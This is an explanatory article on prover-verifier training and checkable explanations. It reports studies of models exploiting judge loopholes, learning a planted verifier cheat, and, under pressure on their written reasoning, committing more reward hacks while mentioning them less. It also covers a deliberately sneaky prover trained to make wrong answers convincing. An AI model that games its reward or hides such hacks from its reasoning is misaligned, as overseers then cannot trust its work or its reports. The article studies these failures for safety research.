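| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translator gets the largest penalty for the two unconvincing versions, because every below-average score gets a flat penalty of 2. The most convincing version gets a larger penalty than the next one, but with four versions the rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average version is always penalized less than a below-average one. The reward therefore still favors making wrong answers fairly convincing. Setting the reward to −V′ for every version of a wrong solution would remove that incentive.

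A test with human judges could settle whether the method helps. The judges would see the solver's answer alone, with the solver's own solution, or with the translation. The researchers could then add the sneaky model's translations, in random order, to find out whether they mislead people.

### Moving beyond school mathematics

Grade-school problems are unusually well suited to this kind of training because their solutions follow a few standard patterns, each step is short, and software can check the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues trained only on these problems and didn't test whether the model would also write checkable solutions to other kinds. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would improve explanations in subjects without known answers.

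Some judgments may not have checkable steps. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't readily justify in words. A diagnosis from a scan may be partly like this. Training a model to write convincing steps for such a judgment could produce reasons that a verifier accepts but a doctor can't check.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for another reason why known answers matter. A verifier that never changes could give exactly the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong. Training would look identical in both cases, so developers couldn't tell from the training record which case they were in, even if they collected more verdicts from the same verifier.

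They demonstrated the danger with a small model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were right. The researchers had deliberately made this cheat possible and had first shown the model examples of it, so these figures don't indicate how often such cheating happens in practice.

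Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers against the truth and use the errors found to steer the training. The model got 97.2 per cent of answers right when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 per cent when a quarter were. The prover-verifier game is similar, because each new verifier learns from wrong solutions that the last one accepted. But this works only if someone knows that those solutions were wrong. Without known answers, retraining the verifier on its own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes.

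### Which flaws a model finds

AI judges can have very crude flaws. Some will accept a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these flaws a model in training would exploit first. They predicted it from what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

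With 256 responses per step, a trick that the model uses 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 5. A trick that the model uses 0.3 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The model should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main training runs, and in all 12 it began with the trick that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first trick in only 6 of those 12 runs. Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training, and they saw no exploitation in runs without planted tricks. The study is therefore better evidence about which flaw a model exploits first than about how often models find flaws unaided.

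Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the model rarely finds the right answer, a response that succeeds through a trick may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. This is a concern for checkable explanations, because people need them most on hard problems.

A sneaky prover can expose such flaws early, while developers still have known answers to correct them, but it exposes only the flaws that its own tricks exploit. Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to attack their verifiers and acknowledge that their tests were far from complete.

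The AI judge's crudest flaws are probably the least dangerous to people, because a person who is given a stray symbol as an explanation will reject it at once. People would find it harder to notice flaws they share with the judge, such as a tendency to trust a fluent argument. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong outputs from a model after it was trained to win approval, and an AI judge with the same weakness would reward a model for producing such outputs.

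### The limits of a single message

In both language-model experiments, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) analyses what this format can achieve. In complexity theory, one message is enough for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a path through a maze. If the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, the verifier can check problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much more.

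A single message proving that a player can force a win in a long board game would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, which can be impossibly long. In a conversation, the verifier can choose what to challenge and can use carefully designed questions to catch a false claim without covering every case.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found a gap in the theory of the one-message game. Anil and colleagues had proved that, under certain restrictions on the players, the stable outcomes of the verifier-first game are exactly the good proof systems. Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a problem for which this fails without those restrictions. The problem has a good proof system, but reaching a stable outcome neither guarantees such a system nor is necessary for one. Kirchner and colleagues proved a result for their version of the game, but it assumes that the prover can produce any solution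 and always gives the same one to the same problem, neither of which is true of language models.

These results concern extreme cases, and one message can easily convey a one-page solution to a school problem. The results matter more for long arguments, where a reader may need to ask why a step holds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the verifier and prover exchange messages over several rounds, as people already do with chatbots.

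### Leaving the reasoning alone

In Kirchner and colleagues' method, the text that the verifier scores is also the model's reasoning. Training the model to convince a judge could therefore change what it reveals about itself. They warn that this pressure might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

A training run at Google had a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines what happened when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The report tracked reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

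- Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often throughout training, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show whether that pressure also caused the increase in hacking.

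Developers can also put such pressure on the reasoning without meaning to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes.

Rewarding solutions that a verifier can check needn't have this effect. A sound verifier wouldn't reward the model for leaving out a necessary step. But a flawed verifier might give higher scores to reasoning that omits a doubt, a guess or an answer taken from elsewhere, and the model could learn to omit these even if it still relied on them.

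Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to reason as accurately as it can and a second to turn the result into a justification for people. Kim and Lee follow this plan with a solver and a translator. The verifier never scores the solver's reasoning, so it doesn't reward the solver for concealing anything. Judges can check the answer by reading the translation, and auditors can look for shortcuts in the original reasoning.

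This arrangement may not work for the auditor, because the solver still trains for correctness alone, which eventually made the reasoning unintelligible in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. If the translator replaces a lucky guess with a valid proof, the judge will be right to accept the answer but won't learn that the solver guessed. Developers would have to keep both texts, testing the translation by how well it helps people tell right answers from wrong and the reasoning by how well it predicts what the solver will do.
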